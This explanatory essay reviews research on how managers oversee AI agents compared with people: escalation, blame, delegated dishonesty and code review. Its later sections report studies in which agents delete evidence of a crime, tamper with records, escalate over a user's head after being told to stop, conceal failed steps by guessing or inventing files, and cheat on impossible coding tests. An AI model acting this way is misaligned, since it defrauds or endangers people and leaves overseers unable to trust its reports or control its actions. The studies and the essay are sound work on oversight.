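Besides handing out tasks, a team leader has to find out what the members know and use it to reach a decision. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested whether people who do this well with human followers also do it well with AI agents. Each of 249 leaders led six groups of three people and six groups of three agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. About half led the people first, and the rest began with the agents.

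Each group had to solve puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Every member held some clues that the others lacked, and the followers could talk only to the leader. The leader questioned them, put the clues together and stated how likely each of five answers was. Because the researchers assigned leaders to several human groups at random, they could separate a leader's effect from the luck of having able followers.

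Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation better raised a group's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, whether the followers were people or AI agents. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, compared with 10% for leaders one standard deviation below average.

People who led human followers well also tended to lead AI agents well. Leaders' scores with people and with agents had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error. Some of this overlap came from skills such as solving puzzles and typing quickly, which the researchers had tested beforehand. Controlling for those skills lowered the correlation to 0.52, or 0.69 with the correction.

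Successful leaders also behaved similarly with human followers and with AI agents. They asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their followers and said "we" more often, but did not write more words overall. A positive tone was linked to better results in human groups but had no clear link to results with agents. Some leaders said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and sometimes suggested a better way to approach the puzzle.

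This is the best evidence so far that supervising people and AI agents draws on a common skill, which includes asking good questions and combining the answers. A firm choosing someone to run a team of agents could reasonably start with people who already lead human teams well. It should be more careful about volunteers, because leaders who overestimated their own performance were more eager to lead again, whether their followers were people or agents.

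The overlap may be smaller at work. Both tests used the same kind of puzzle, so any puzzle-solving ability that the earlier tests missed would have raised both scores. The agents also received instructions similar to those for the human followers, because the researchers wanted a cheaper way to measure leadership of people ($23 per participant with AI, compared with $114 with humans). Supervising an agent that spends three hours changing records in an accounting system may require abilities that questioning a follower about clues does not.

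The followers supplied clues, not finished work, so leaders had no reports to inspect or send back. Leaders also could not escalate. An unsure leader could divide the probability among several answers, but could not pay for a second opinion or pass the puzzle to someone more expert. Followers could speak only to the leader, so they could not escalate to anyone higher either. A leader could therefore score well in both tests and still refer too many or too few of an agent's reports to the controller.

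One result is indirectly relevant to that decision. Leaders who judged their own performance more accurately contributed more to their human groups (a correlation of 0.21). With AI agents, the correlation was slightly weaker (0.16) and could be due to chance. A supervisor needs this kind of self-knowledge to decide when her own check is good enough, but the experiment did not test whether leaders who have it escalate the right problems.

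## An experiment on reviewing the same documents from an AI tool, an AI employee and a human employee

In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers reviewed identical documents attributed to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee, then decided whether someone else should review them again. The leaders in the puzzle experiment could not inspect and refer finished work in this way. The Wiles experiment appears to be the only one so far that measures how readily supervisors escalate an AI's work compared with a person's.

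On average, calling the AI an employee made no detectable difference to how well managers checked the documents or how often they escalated them. But a minority of managers, those whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, caught fewer errors and asked for more help when they saw the "AI employee" label. This second result attracted press attention.

### AI agents on the chart

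Before the experiment, the researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, about 85% of them in the United States. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on an organisation chart or on a "work chart", a newer kind of chart that includes both people and AI.

Wiles and colleagues illustrate the practice with an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which handles a finance department's invoices. It has a job title and monthly performance reviews, and colleagues write to it at a shared inbox. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and schedules routine payments, but a manager has to sign off before any money leaves the company. The same software could do the same work without a name or job title.

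The 23% is a share of managers, not companies, and the managers came from a commercial network of experts. Some of their answers are also hard to reconcile, since 18% of those who reported agents on a chart also said their organisation discourages AI use, compared with 9% of the others. Large companies may send mixed messages, or some managers may have answered hastily.

### The review task

About a week later, the managers received five documents with errors planted in them and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. Finance managers saw budget documents and human resources managers saw job descriptions. The researchers assigned each manager at random to one of three stories about who had drafted them:

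- **AI tool:** the manager had recently started using a generative AI tool and had drafted the documents with it.
- **AI employee:** the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI system that had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's chart.
- **Human employee:** the drafts came from "Alex", who had the same position and six months on the team, and had previously done a similar job elsewhere.

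Of the 1,261 managers, 857 returned for this session. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, which left 813. Another 100 did not submit their documents, so the results on catching errors cover 713 people. The March 2026 draft of the paper dates the fieldwork to January 2025, evidently by mistake, since the study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), dates the experiment to 9 to 16 January 2026 and its ethics approval to December 2025.

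The main measure of how well managers found errors was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision, the share of flagged items that are real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that a manager flags. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and the finance manager flags ten passages, seven of which contain real errors. Her precision is 0.70 and her recall is 0.35. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, or 0.47. If she flagged a hundred passages to be safe and caught all 20 errors, her recall would rise to 1, but her precision would fall to 0.20 and her F1 to 0.33.

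Her score of 0.47 would be close to the average in the experiment. The score covers only the documents a manager reviewed, so someone who read two carefully could score higher than someone who skimmed all five.

Wiles and colleagues measured escalation with two questions. The first asked whether the manager would like someone else to review the documents as well. Among managers in the tool group whose companies list no AI agents, 98% said yes. Saying yes had no drawback, so this question is a poor measure of when managers think they need a second opinion.

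On the second question, which had stakes, managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had. Only 45% of the same managers asked for a review this time. Under these rules, a manager should ask whenever she thinks she probably missed most of the errors.

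Managers who saw the tool label caught 41% of the errors on average, which means many of those who declined a review probably gave up tickets. By the researchers' measure, managers in the tool group made the right choice 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is direct evidence against the economic models' assumption that supervisors know how many errors they catch.

### Results for all managers

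The AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome across all managers:

| Outcome | AI tool | Change with AI employee label | Change with human label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| Share of errors caught | 41% | −0.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Asked for a review that could cost tickets | 46% | +2 points | −1 point |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves, out of 100 | 59 | −1.5 | −3.4 |
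| Would give the drafter some authority to decide | 43% | +6 points | +23 points |
| Would coach the drafter | 84% | +3 points | +8 points |

The standard error implies that the AI employee label changed the average F1 score for checking by between −0.04 and +0.03, which rules out a large effect in either direction. The result for escalation is much less precise, with a plausible range from a 6-point decrease in requests to an 11-point increase.

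Some managers may not have noticed the label. When the researchers asked who had drafted the documents, 76% of the tool group and 74% of the human group answered correctly, compared with 89% of the AI employee group. Such inattention would make any true effect look smaller.

The changes with the human label in the last two rows of the table are statistically significant. After reviewing the same flawed documents, about 66% of managers would have given Alex at least some authority to decide without further approval, compared with about 48% for ALEX-3 and 43% for the tool. By contrast, people in the donation experiments by Hüholt and Szech delegated more readily to an AI than to a stranger. In this experiment, the human was a colleague with six months on the team, and the authority would have covered future work instead of a single decision.

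The question may have exaggerated this gap, since the answers ranged from full autonomy to "do not use", which suits software better than a colleague. The result on coaching is easier to interpret. About 92% of managers were willing to give Alex feedback to improve later drafts, compared with 87% for ALEX-3. Managers therefore said they were a little more inclined to correct a person than an AI, though they had no chance to act on it.

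### Managers whose companies list AI agents

The researchers then looked separately at managers who had reported AI agents on their company's charts. The following figures come from adding each estimated effect of a label to the average for the tool group:

| Outcome in companies that list AI agents | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
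| Asked for a review that could cost tickets | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility assigned to the manager, out of 100 | 51 | 42 | 57 |

Compared with the tool label, the AI employee label lowered these managers' F1 score by 7 points on a 100-point scale. If the documents contained 20 errors, a typical manager would catch about six instead of seven or eight. Requests for a second review rose by 22 points. Managers assigned about 9 points less responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

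In the other companies, the label had almost no effect. F1 rose by about 1.5 points and requests for review fell by about 3, and both changes could easily be due to chance.

The March draft, which contains the detailed tables, is marked preliminary, and later accounts differ slightly on how much checking dropped. Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* gives 16% for the July 2026 version. A newer version by Wiles and colleagues, which the blogger Ragnar Heil summarised in November 2026, gives 17%. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* gives 18% for the researchers' Harvard Business Review article. Some of the variation may come from the choice of measure, because in the March draft F1 fell by about 16% and the share of errors caught by about 19%. The escalation and responsibility figures are the same in the March draft and the version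 Heil describes.

A more serious discrepancy is that BCG's summary applies the 18% to managers in general, as does O'Donnell (2026) in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, does the same with the drop in errors caught. A finance director whose company has no agents on its organization chart could reasonably conclude from these accounts that the label would make her staff careless, but the experiment found no sign of that in companies like hers.

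### How far to trust the subgroup result

If managers in the subgroup took part at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 190 of them, or just over 60 for each label. Such small groups make the results uncertain. The label's effect on F1 differed by 8.4 points between companies that list agents and those that don't, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16 points. For escalation, the difference was 25 points, with a range of 8 to 42.

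The escalation result is the stronger of the two. Its standard error implies a p-value of about 0.004, compared with 0.03 for F1. The registration lists five kinds of primary outcome, and testing several outcomes makes a false positive more likely. Multiplying each p-value by five, a simple correction, gives 0.02 for escalation and about 0.16 for F1, so the drop in checking would no longer be significant. The shift in responsibility falls just short of the usual threshold even without a correction.

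The choice of subgroup adds to the uncertainty. The public part of the registration does not mention organisation charts, and Heil notes that this was not the main subgroup the researchers had registered. They justify the choice by arguing that "AI employee" sounds like a figure of speech to most managers but has real meaning in companies that have formally given agents a place. Consistent with this, about 98% of managers in these companies who saw the AI employee label remembered it correctly, compared with 89% elsewhere, though the difference could be due to chance.

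Even if the effect in these companies is real, the chart may not be its cause. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they did not choose which companies put agents on their charts. Those companies differ from the rest in many ways. Their managers were more likely to work at firms with more than 10,000 employees (31%, compared with 17% of other managers) and to be below the level of director (43%, compared with 30%). They also caught fewer errors and took less responsibility even when they saw the tool label.

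Wiles and colleagues tested three alternative explanations by comparing daily users of AI with other managers, technology companies with other industries, and large firms with small ones. None of these comparisons reproduced the pattern. The researchers tested each explanation separately and did not test rank. Rank might contribute to the pattern because junior managers may be more used to passing work up to someone senior, and companies with agents on their organization charts had more junior managers in the sample.

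The stories also differed in how long the AI had been in use, not only in the label. Managers in the tool group had "recently" started using the software, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a system that had apparently done acceptable work for six months. That would not explain why the effect appeared only in some companies, unless managers there had more experience with agents whose work improves or proves reliable over time. A fairer comparison would give the tool and the AI employee the same length of service.

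### The comparison with a human employee

The stories about ALEX-3 and Alex match more closely, since both had spent six months on the team, reported to the manager and appeared on the chart. This makes the human group valuable, but its results are easy to misread.

Across all managers, average F1 scores were almost identical under the human and tool labels. This contradicts Human Resources Director, which reports that only work attributed to a human received careful scrutiny, and Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, which reports that managers were most careful with human work. In companies that list agents, the human label did produce the highest score, 0.49, but each group had so few managers that its lead over the tool label could be chance.

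The March draft is inconsistent about escalation in these companies. Its text describes the effect of the human label as close to zero, but its chart shows a drop of 13.7 points compared with the tool label. The near-zero figure, −0.9 points, comes from a calculation that assumes the human label has the same effect in every company. If the larger figure is right, managers in companies that list agents asked for a second review of ALEX-3's work about 36 points more often than of Alex's. The gap is 23 points if the near-zero figure is right. The version Heil summarises appears to support the larger estimate, since it describes managers as checking more of a human's work themselves and asking for less extra review.

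The draft also tests separately whether managers treat an AI employee differently from a human one, by repeating the earlier regression with the human group as the baseline instead of the tool group. The regression still assumes that the human label has the same effect at every company, so the key estimates are identical (−8.4 points for F1 and +25.1 for escalation) and cannot count as a second confirmation. A stronger test would let the effect of each label vary between companies and then compare ALEX-3 with Alex directly.

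The figures for responsibility are even less comparable. Managers divided 100 points among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and "other". Someone who blamed ALEX-3 could give points to the AI system, but someone who blamed Alex had no matching option and would probably have chosen the team. With the human label, the team's share rose by about 12 points on average and the AI system's fell to zero, as expected with no AI involved. The options were the same for the AI tool and the AI employee, so this problem does not affect the 9-point shift between those two.

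### Why managers asked for a second review

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that managers were "passing the buck" and creating work for colleagues. Emma Wiles similarly told Human Resources Director that, in her view, managers did not necessarily think the AI employee's work was good, but felt that checking it was no longer their job. The later version that Heil summarises calls this a "hot potato" effect and notes that a second review creates a record showing that the manager did not sign off alone.

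The shift in responsibility fits this explanation. So does the contrast with Alex, since managers who simply disliked answering for a subordinate's work should have escalated his too. But managers in the experiment had no blame to avoid by asking for a review. Nobody was going to hold them responsible for a fictional budget, and their tickets depended only on how many errors they had caught. Shifting blame could explain the result only if it was a habit they brought from work.

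The managers may instead have been right to ask for help. They caught only about 30% of the errors under the AI employee label, so most of them stood to gain tickets by asking. In companies that list agents, the label raised the share of correct escalation decisions by about 17 percentage points, by the researchers' measure. Press accounts leave out this result, which makes the rise in escalation look more justified. The result also fits the economic models, in which weaker checking can justify more escalation.

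However, better decisions do not prove that these managers knew they had checked badly. Suppose 80 of every 100 managers missed most of the errors. If 22 more of the 100, chosen at random, asked for a review, about 18 would be right to ask and 4 would be wrong. The number of correct decisions would rise by about 13, even though the managers were no better at judging their own checking. The researchers also compared each manager's decision with her own opinion of how well she had done. On that measure the AI employee label brought no improvement, and managers' confidence in signing off hardly changed. This makes it less likely that they asked for reviews because they noticed their weaker checking.

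Doubts about the AI, or faith in a more expert second reviewer, would explain why managers caught fewer errors only if they had already decided to leave the work to someone else. The managers decided whether to escalate after the review, but they may have expected to be able to refer the documents, as they could at work. An experiment could test this by telling some managers in advance that no second reviewer is available. If they then checked ALEX-3's work as closely as the tool's, the prospect of escalation would be the likely reason that managers caught fewer errors in the original experiment.

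The experiment ended before any second review took place, so it is unknown whether the extra reviews would make up for the weaker checking. As a rough estimate, second reviewers would have to catch about 37% of the errors that reached them for the final documents to contain as few errors under the AI employee label as under the tool label. Managers in the tool group caught about the same share themselves. The company would then need 22 more reviews per hundred managers to get the same quality. With better reviewers, the documents might improve, provided that managers who needed help were at least as likely to ask for it as the rest.

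This estimate concerns referrals by supervisors, but other researchers have begun to measure how agents escalate problems. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers, includes 49 checks across 37 tasks of whether an agent promptly reports problems, risks and evidence to the person who decides. An agent that did this well would help the finance manager see which reports need attention, but she would still have to judge whether she can resolve the problem herself or should take it to the controller.

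### One owner for each agent

Companies often give agents names and roles in the hope that staff will accept them more easily, but the experiment offers little evidence that this works. The AI employee label made managers overall about 11 points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but it did not increase the share who wanted to adopt AI tools, which was already close to 90%.

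The evidence that such labels harm morale is also weaker than some summaries imply. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues list damage to professional identity and trust among the findings of their randomised experiment. But in the March draft, the evidence on trust comes from the survey, where managers whose leaders called AI a teammate tended to report less trust in how their company would use it. The companies' other policies could explain that pattern. In the experiment, the label had no detectable effect on worries about job security.

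Kropp told Rogelberg that he was warning companies to manage the change in behaviour, not advising them against naming their AI systems or putting them on an organisation chart. The researchers' main recommendation is to give every agent one named human owner who answers for its mistakes. For example, the finance manager might own the agent that drafts budgets, and would remain responsible for an error even after the controller had reviewed the report.

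The experiment did not test this remedy, but its results suggest that naming an owner alone may not be enough. Managers in the AI employee group already knew that ALEX-3 reported to them and that they were supposed to review its work, yet those in companies that list agents still assigned more of the responsibility to the AI. An owner may need to know beforehand what will happen if she approves a faulty report. Researchers could test this by telling half of the managers that they alone will be held responsible for any remaining errors, then seeing whether those managers check more carefully or just ask for more reviews.

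Wiles and colleagues also recommend minimum review standards for important decisions, and procedures to keep managers from escalating work instead of checking it themselves. A company might require a manager to trace the ten largest figures in a budget to their sources before referring it to the controller, and to include a note of what she checked and what she could not settle. The controller could then start with the doubtful items instead of repeating the whole review.

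## Experiments on blame, responsibility and improper instructions

A supervisor who has to answer for an agent's mistakes has a reason to look for them. If she can blame someone else for most of the loss, she may skip a check that would be worthwhile for the firm, as in the earlier worked example. Her choice depends on how much blame she expects, which in turn depends on how people judge someone whose AI has failed.

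The experiments on blame and responsibility seem to disagree. People assign a human more of the responsibility when the human's partner is an AI, but there are signs that they punish a person less for a failure that a machine caused.

### A larger share beside an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processes bank loans. One member is a person, and the other is either a second person or an AI system. An audit finds that the team made a mistake, but the story doesn't indicate which member caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the first person.

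| Study and mistake | Person judged | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1: discriminatory lending | The participant | 41 | 48 |
| 2: falsified client finances | Another employee | 51 | 65 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Another employee | 54 | 65 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | The participant | 48 | 59 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Another employee | 55 | 64 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | The participant | 45 | 56 |

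The gap ranged from 7 to 14 points. It was about as large for a filing error that made another team work some overtime as for falsified accounts. People judged themselves less harshly than they judged others, but they still took more responsibility when working alongside an AI than alongside a colleague.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the gap to *perceived autonomy*, meaning how freely each team member seems to choose what to do. An AI works within limits that people set, so the human looks like the one who could have questioned or stopped the decision. In the second study, participants rated two humans as about equally autonomous, but in the mixed team they rated the human as much more autonomous than the AI. These ratings statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect on responsibility. Neither the AI's apparent mental abilities nor a feeling of being threatened by AI explained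 the gap.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but didn't vary it. Participants also rated it after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have called the AI constrained because they had just blamed the human. A better test would be to tell some participants that the AI is allowed to approve loans by itself. If the explanation is right, the human's share of responsibility should shrink as agents receive more authority.

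The cases were also imaginary, so participants faced no consequences for accepting responsibility for a fictional loan. The researchers did not preregister the studies or measure whether people who felt more responsible would check more, report the error or apologise. The partners were teammates rather than subordinates. A finance manager already answers for her analyst's work, so her share of the responsibility may start well above half and have less room to rise when an agent replaces the analyst. In the document-review experiment, the "AI employee" label moved responsibility away from managers whose companies list agents, although that result compares two descriptions of an AI, not an AI with a person.

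### A lighter penalty when the machine fails

In a 2019 experiment with real money, reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 people at a German university solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another person's bonus. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other, and the algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and set an amount in advance for each possible outcome.

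| Who failed | Group with a human delegate | Group with an algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| The decision-maker | +€0.73 | +€0.85 |
| The delegate | +€0.83 | +€1.30 |

On average, people paid the decision-maker something even after a failure, so "punishment" here means a smaller reward. Decision-makers got 44 cents more when the algorithm they had relied on failed than when they failed themselves, a statistically significant difference. With a human delegate, the difference was 10 cents and could be due to chance.

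Feier and colleagues conclude that machines help people escape punishment, but they tested each group separately. A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other does not show that the groups differ. Based on the published figures, the p-value for the difference between the groups is about 0.2, so the machine's advantage over the human delegate could easily be chance. Participants did not act as if they expected this advantage either, since the difference between the 56% who delegated to the algorithm and the 46% who delegated to the person could also be chance.

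### A share and a total

The two findings could both be correct. Participants in Nyilasy and colleagues' study divided a fixed amount of responsibility between two parties, while those in Feier and colleagues' study could be as harsh or as lenient as they liked, so the total could change.

Other research suggests that total blame shrinks when a machine is at fault. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, described a company whose first screening of job applicants systematically marked women down. In their second study, participants rated their outrage at 73 out of 100 if a human resources specialist had done the screening and 61 if an algorithm had. A person who takes a larger share of a smaller total may therefore end up no worse off. As a rough illustration, half of 73 and 60% of 61 are both about 37.

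In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), people held selfish decision-makers who had followed an AI's advice more responsible than those who had followed a human's, but punished both groups equally.

The two experiments also differ in that nobody could tell who had made the lending error, whereas the delegate had clearly caused the failure in the puzzle experiment. If the finance manager and an agent both edit a budget and neither can explain a wrong figure in it, she is in the loan officer's position and may get most of the blame. If a log shows that the agent misread an exchange rate in a report it wrote alone, she is closer to the delegator who was treated leniently. Neither experiment covers the most common case in supervision, in which she checks the agent's report, misses the error and signs it.

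### Outrage and reporting

Bigman and colleagues attribute the weaker outrage to perceived motive, since people are angry at discrimination partly because they see prejudice behind it. Participants saw less prejudice in the algorithm (59 out of 100) than in the specialist (75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. The researchers had first run the study with 240 people, found no significant gap and then registered a plan to recruit about 800, which makes this study's result a little less convincing. However, five further studies found the same pattern for race, age and sex, including one with 1,503 people in Britain, where the gap was small.

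Participants were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable if an algorithm, rather than a person, had discriminated, and they gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports a similar pattern for people's wish to punish.

In contrast, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reported four studies in which 1,252 people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human for the same act. Bigman worked on both projects, so a difference between research groups does not obviously explain the conflicting results. Attitudes may depend heavily on the details of the scenario.

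None of this work measured whether anyone reported the misconduct, and there appears to be no experiment on whether employees report or protest an AI agent's misconduct as readily as a colleague's. Ratings of outrage are a poor substitute because anger may push people to complain, but someone who reports a colleague also risks retaliation, losing a friend and getting the colleague fired. Reporting an agent carries fewer of those risks, so workers might do it more often even though it angers them less. Or they might treat the problem as a software fault, correct the output and tell nobody. If the agent had been splitting invoices to keep them under an approval limit, for example, the compliance department would then never find out.

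An experiment could test this by planting the split invoices in a set of accounts, attributing them to either an AI agent or a human analyst, and recording whether the supervisor quietly corrects the invoices or refers them to compliance.

### Vague goals and dishonest results

Sometimes the misconduct starts with the supervisor. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments on what happens when people can have a machine cheat for them. Most used a standard test of honesty in which participants see a die roll and report the number, earning from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6, so they can cheat by reporting a higher number than they saw.

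In the first study, 597 people reported ten die rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Some of those who delegated wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if 2, report 2". Others chose one of three sets of past reports, ranging from honest to fully dishonest, for the machine to learn from. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the rolls were reported | Share who were honest |
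|---|---:|
| By the participant | 95% |
| By a machine following explicit rules | 75% |
| By a machine trained on chosen examples | 50% |
| By a machine given a goal on a dial | 15% |

The second study made delegation optional and found almost the same pattern among the roughly half of participants who delegated. Köbis and colleagues argue that most people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if 2, report 6" can't avoid seeing themselves that way, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. This resembles the moral wiggle room in the donation experiments, where people also reported feeling less responsible after delegating.

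The 15% includes only participants who chose full accuracy. The other 85% counted as cheating, whether they moved the dial one notch or turned it all the way. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, puts the share who chose the maximum at between a third and a half. These two studies show that people cheat more through a vague instruction to a machine than in person. Neither study had a human delegate, so they don't show that people would cheat less if they gave the same vague goal to a human analyst.

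Managers give vague goals to people too. "Make sure we come in under budget" can mean cutting travel or holding December's invoices until January. An analyst may ask which the manager meant, and she must then either ask for the improper method explicitly or drop it. An agent that picks the most effective method without asking doesn't force that choice. She can still make herself face it by writing down what the agent may not do, along with the goal.

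### Refusal as a check from below

Later experiments in the series let people write instructions in ordinary language, which allowed a direct comparison of human and machine subordinates. In the die-roll version, 390 people wrote one set of instructions for a person and another for an AI model. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents, with a bonus for following the instructions. A second version used a tax task, in which participants earned money, had to declare it and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross.

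Participants did not ask for clearly more cheating from the AI than from a human. Their requests in the die-roll task did not differ significantly. In the tax task, they wanted the AI to declare 83% of their income and the human to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant gap.

Human and machine agents differed far more in their responses. Both nearly always obeyed honest instructions, but when told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of people and 93% of GPT-4's runs did so in the die-roll task, as did 26% and 61% in the tax task. The difference persisted when the researchers gave each group the instructions meant for the other, so the wording of the requests does not explain it.

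In the tax results, people and GPT-4 were equally likely to declare all of the income, at 35% each, but 39% of people declared part of it, compared with 4% of GPT-4's runs. Many human agents compromised instead of refusing, which complicates the picture of principled human refusal. An analyst who holds back two invoices when his manager asked him to hold back ten has limited the damage, but he has still taken part, and nobody above the manager has learned of the request.

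A subordinate who may refuse an improper order is a check on the supervisor even when nobody inspects the supervisor's work. The check is stronger when more people have to comply. Suppose one employee must prepare an improper payment and another must post it, and each would comply with probability 0.42, independently of the other. Only about 18% of such orders would go through. If one agent does both jobs and complies with probability 0.93, 93% would go through. Using two agents would not help much if they run on the same model, since they would probably respond alike.

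People in real offices may be more or less willing to refuse than this calculation assumes. The human agents in the experiment were strangers to the person giving the order and lost only a small bonus by refusing, whereas an analyst who refuses may lose a promotion. But an analyst can also be prosecuted for false accounts, and he can tell the auditors what his manager asked for. That risk may stop the manager from asking at all. The experiment could not capture this deterrent, which may be why people asked humans and machines for nearly the same amount of cheating. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence, because the instruction exists in writing, but this evidence deters only a manager who expects someone to read it.

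*Employees adhere more to unethical instructions from human than AI supervisors* (2024) reports that, in four experiments with 1,701 people, participants were less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one. A manager who passes an improper order to her analyst through an agent might therefore meet more resistance than if she gave it herself.

Firms can try to make agents refuse improper instructions. Köbis and colleagues tested three warnings, placing each either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. A general reminder about honesty had little effect on most models. The most effective warning was a ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the request. But someone has to foresee each kind of misconduct to write such a ban, and a manager who wants false figures will not add it. The firm would have to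 add it through software that she cannot edit.

Another experiment in the series suggests that the choice of agent is also a weak point. When people could choose a human or machine agent based on its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

### Whether newer models refuse

These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which date from 2023 or 2024 and have long been superseded. No one appears to have repeated the human comparison with current models. Tests of newer models without a human comparison show that refusal now varies widely from one model to another.

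Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested 16 models in January 2026. Each played an agent that monitors staff messages at a fictional firm, with orders to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee finds evidence of fraud, confronts the chief executive and then writes that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the agent to delete the employee's messages. Agents deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, ten per model. Twelve models did so in at least half of their runs, while GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-5.2 also tried to get help for the employee in every run.

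Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating on die rolls, so a model can refuse to cover up a violent crime and still falsify reports worth a few cents. Most improper instructions in a finance department are closer to the die-roll requests.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested agents with a more ordinary fraud. A founder who is closing his start-up asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet, which means removing a line that records a $35,000 transfer to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. These numbers are not a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produce failures and tuned this one against only a few models. Some of the researchers also work for Anthropic, which makes the Claude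 models.

The same model could also behave in opposite ways. In one run, GPT-5.5 removed the transfer from the spreadsheet but refused to rewrite the board minutes to show that directors had approved it. In another, it worked out what the founder had done and escalated over his head, sending details from his laptop to the lawyer handling the closure and warning the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. An employee who did the same might deserve praise or might have misread a legitimate payment. Lynch and colleagues argue that an agent should instead decline to continue, since it could be wrong about the user's guilt.

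A subordinate who acts as a check on a supervisor must also admit when a task has gone wrong. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools to agents based on 11 models. The agents typically hid the problem by guessing results, switching to other sources or inventing files, and instructions not to do this reduced it only a little.

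More recent models differ sharply here too. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 19 of those.

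A firm can at least test in advance how an agent will respond to improper instructions, which it can hardly do with an analyst. It can give the agent a copy of the accounts and a hundred such instructions, then count how many it carries out. Asking the agent what it would do is no substitute. When the same researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 written dilemmas, it never chose the shortcut.

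## Code review records: how reviewers treat work by AI agents and by people

Few employers publish records of how their managers check work, but open-source software projects do. To change such a project, a developer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that others may review before somebody merges it into the software. The request, the comments on it and the final decision all stay public. AI agents now submit requests to the same projects as people, so researchers can compare how reviewers treat the two. But unlike the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, these reviewers see different work from agents and people, so they may treat an agent's request differently because it is better, worse or just shorter.

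A reviewer is also not always the agent's supervisor. The developer who gave the agent its task is, but the reviewer may be a volunteer maintainer who never asked for the change. Such a reviewer is more like a controller who receives a budget report from somebody else's agent.

### The AIDev dataset

Many of these comparisons use AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan released in 2025. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* that AIDev links each request to its description, its outcome, the lines of code it changed, its comments and project details.

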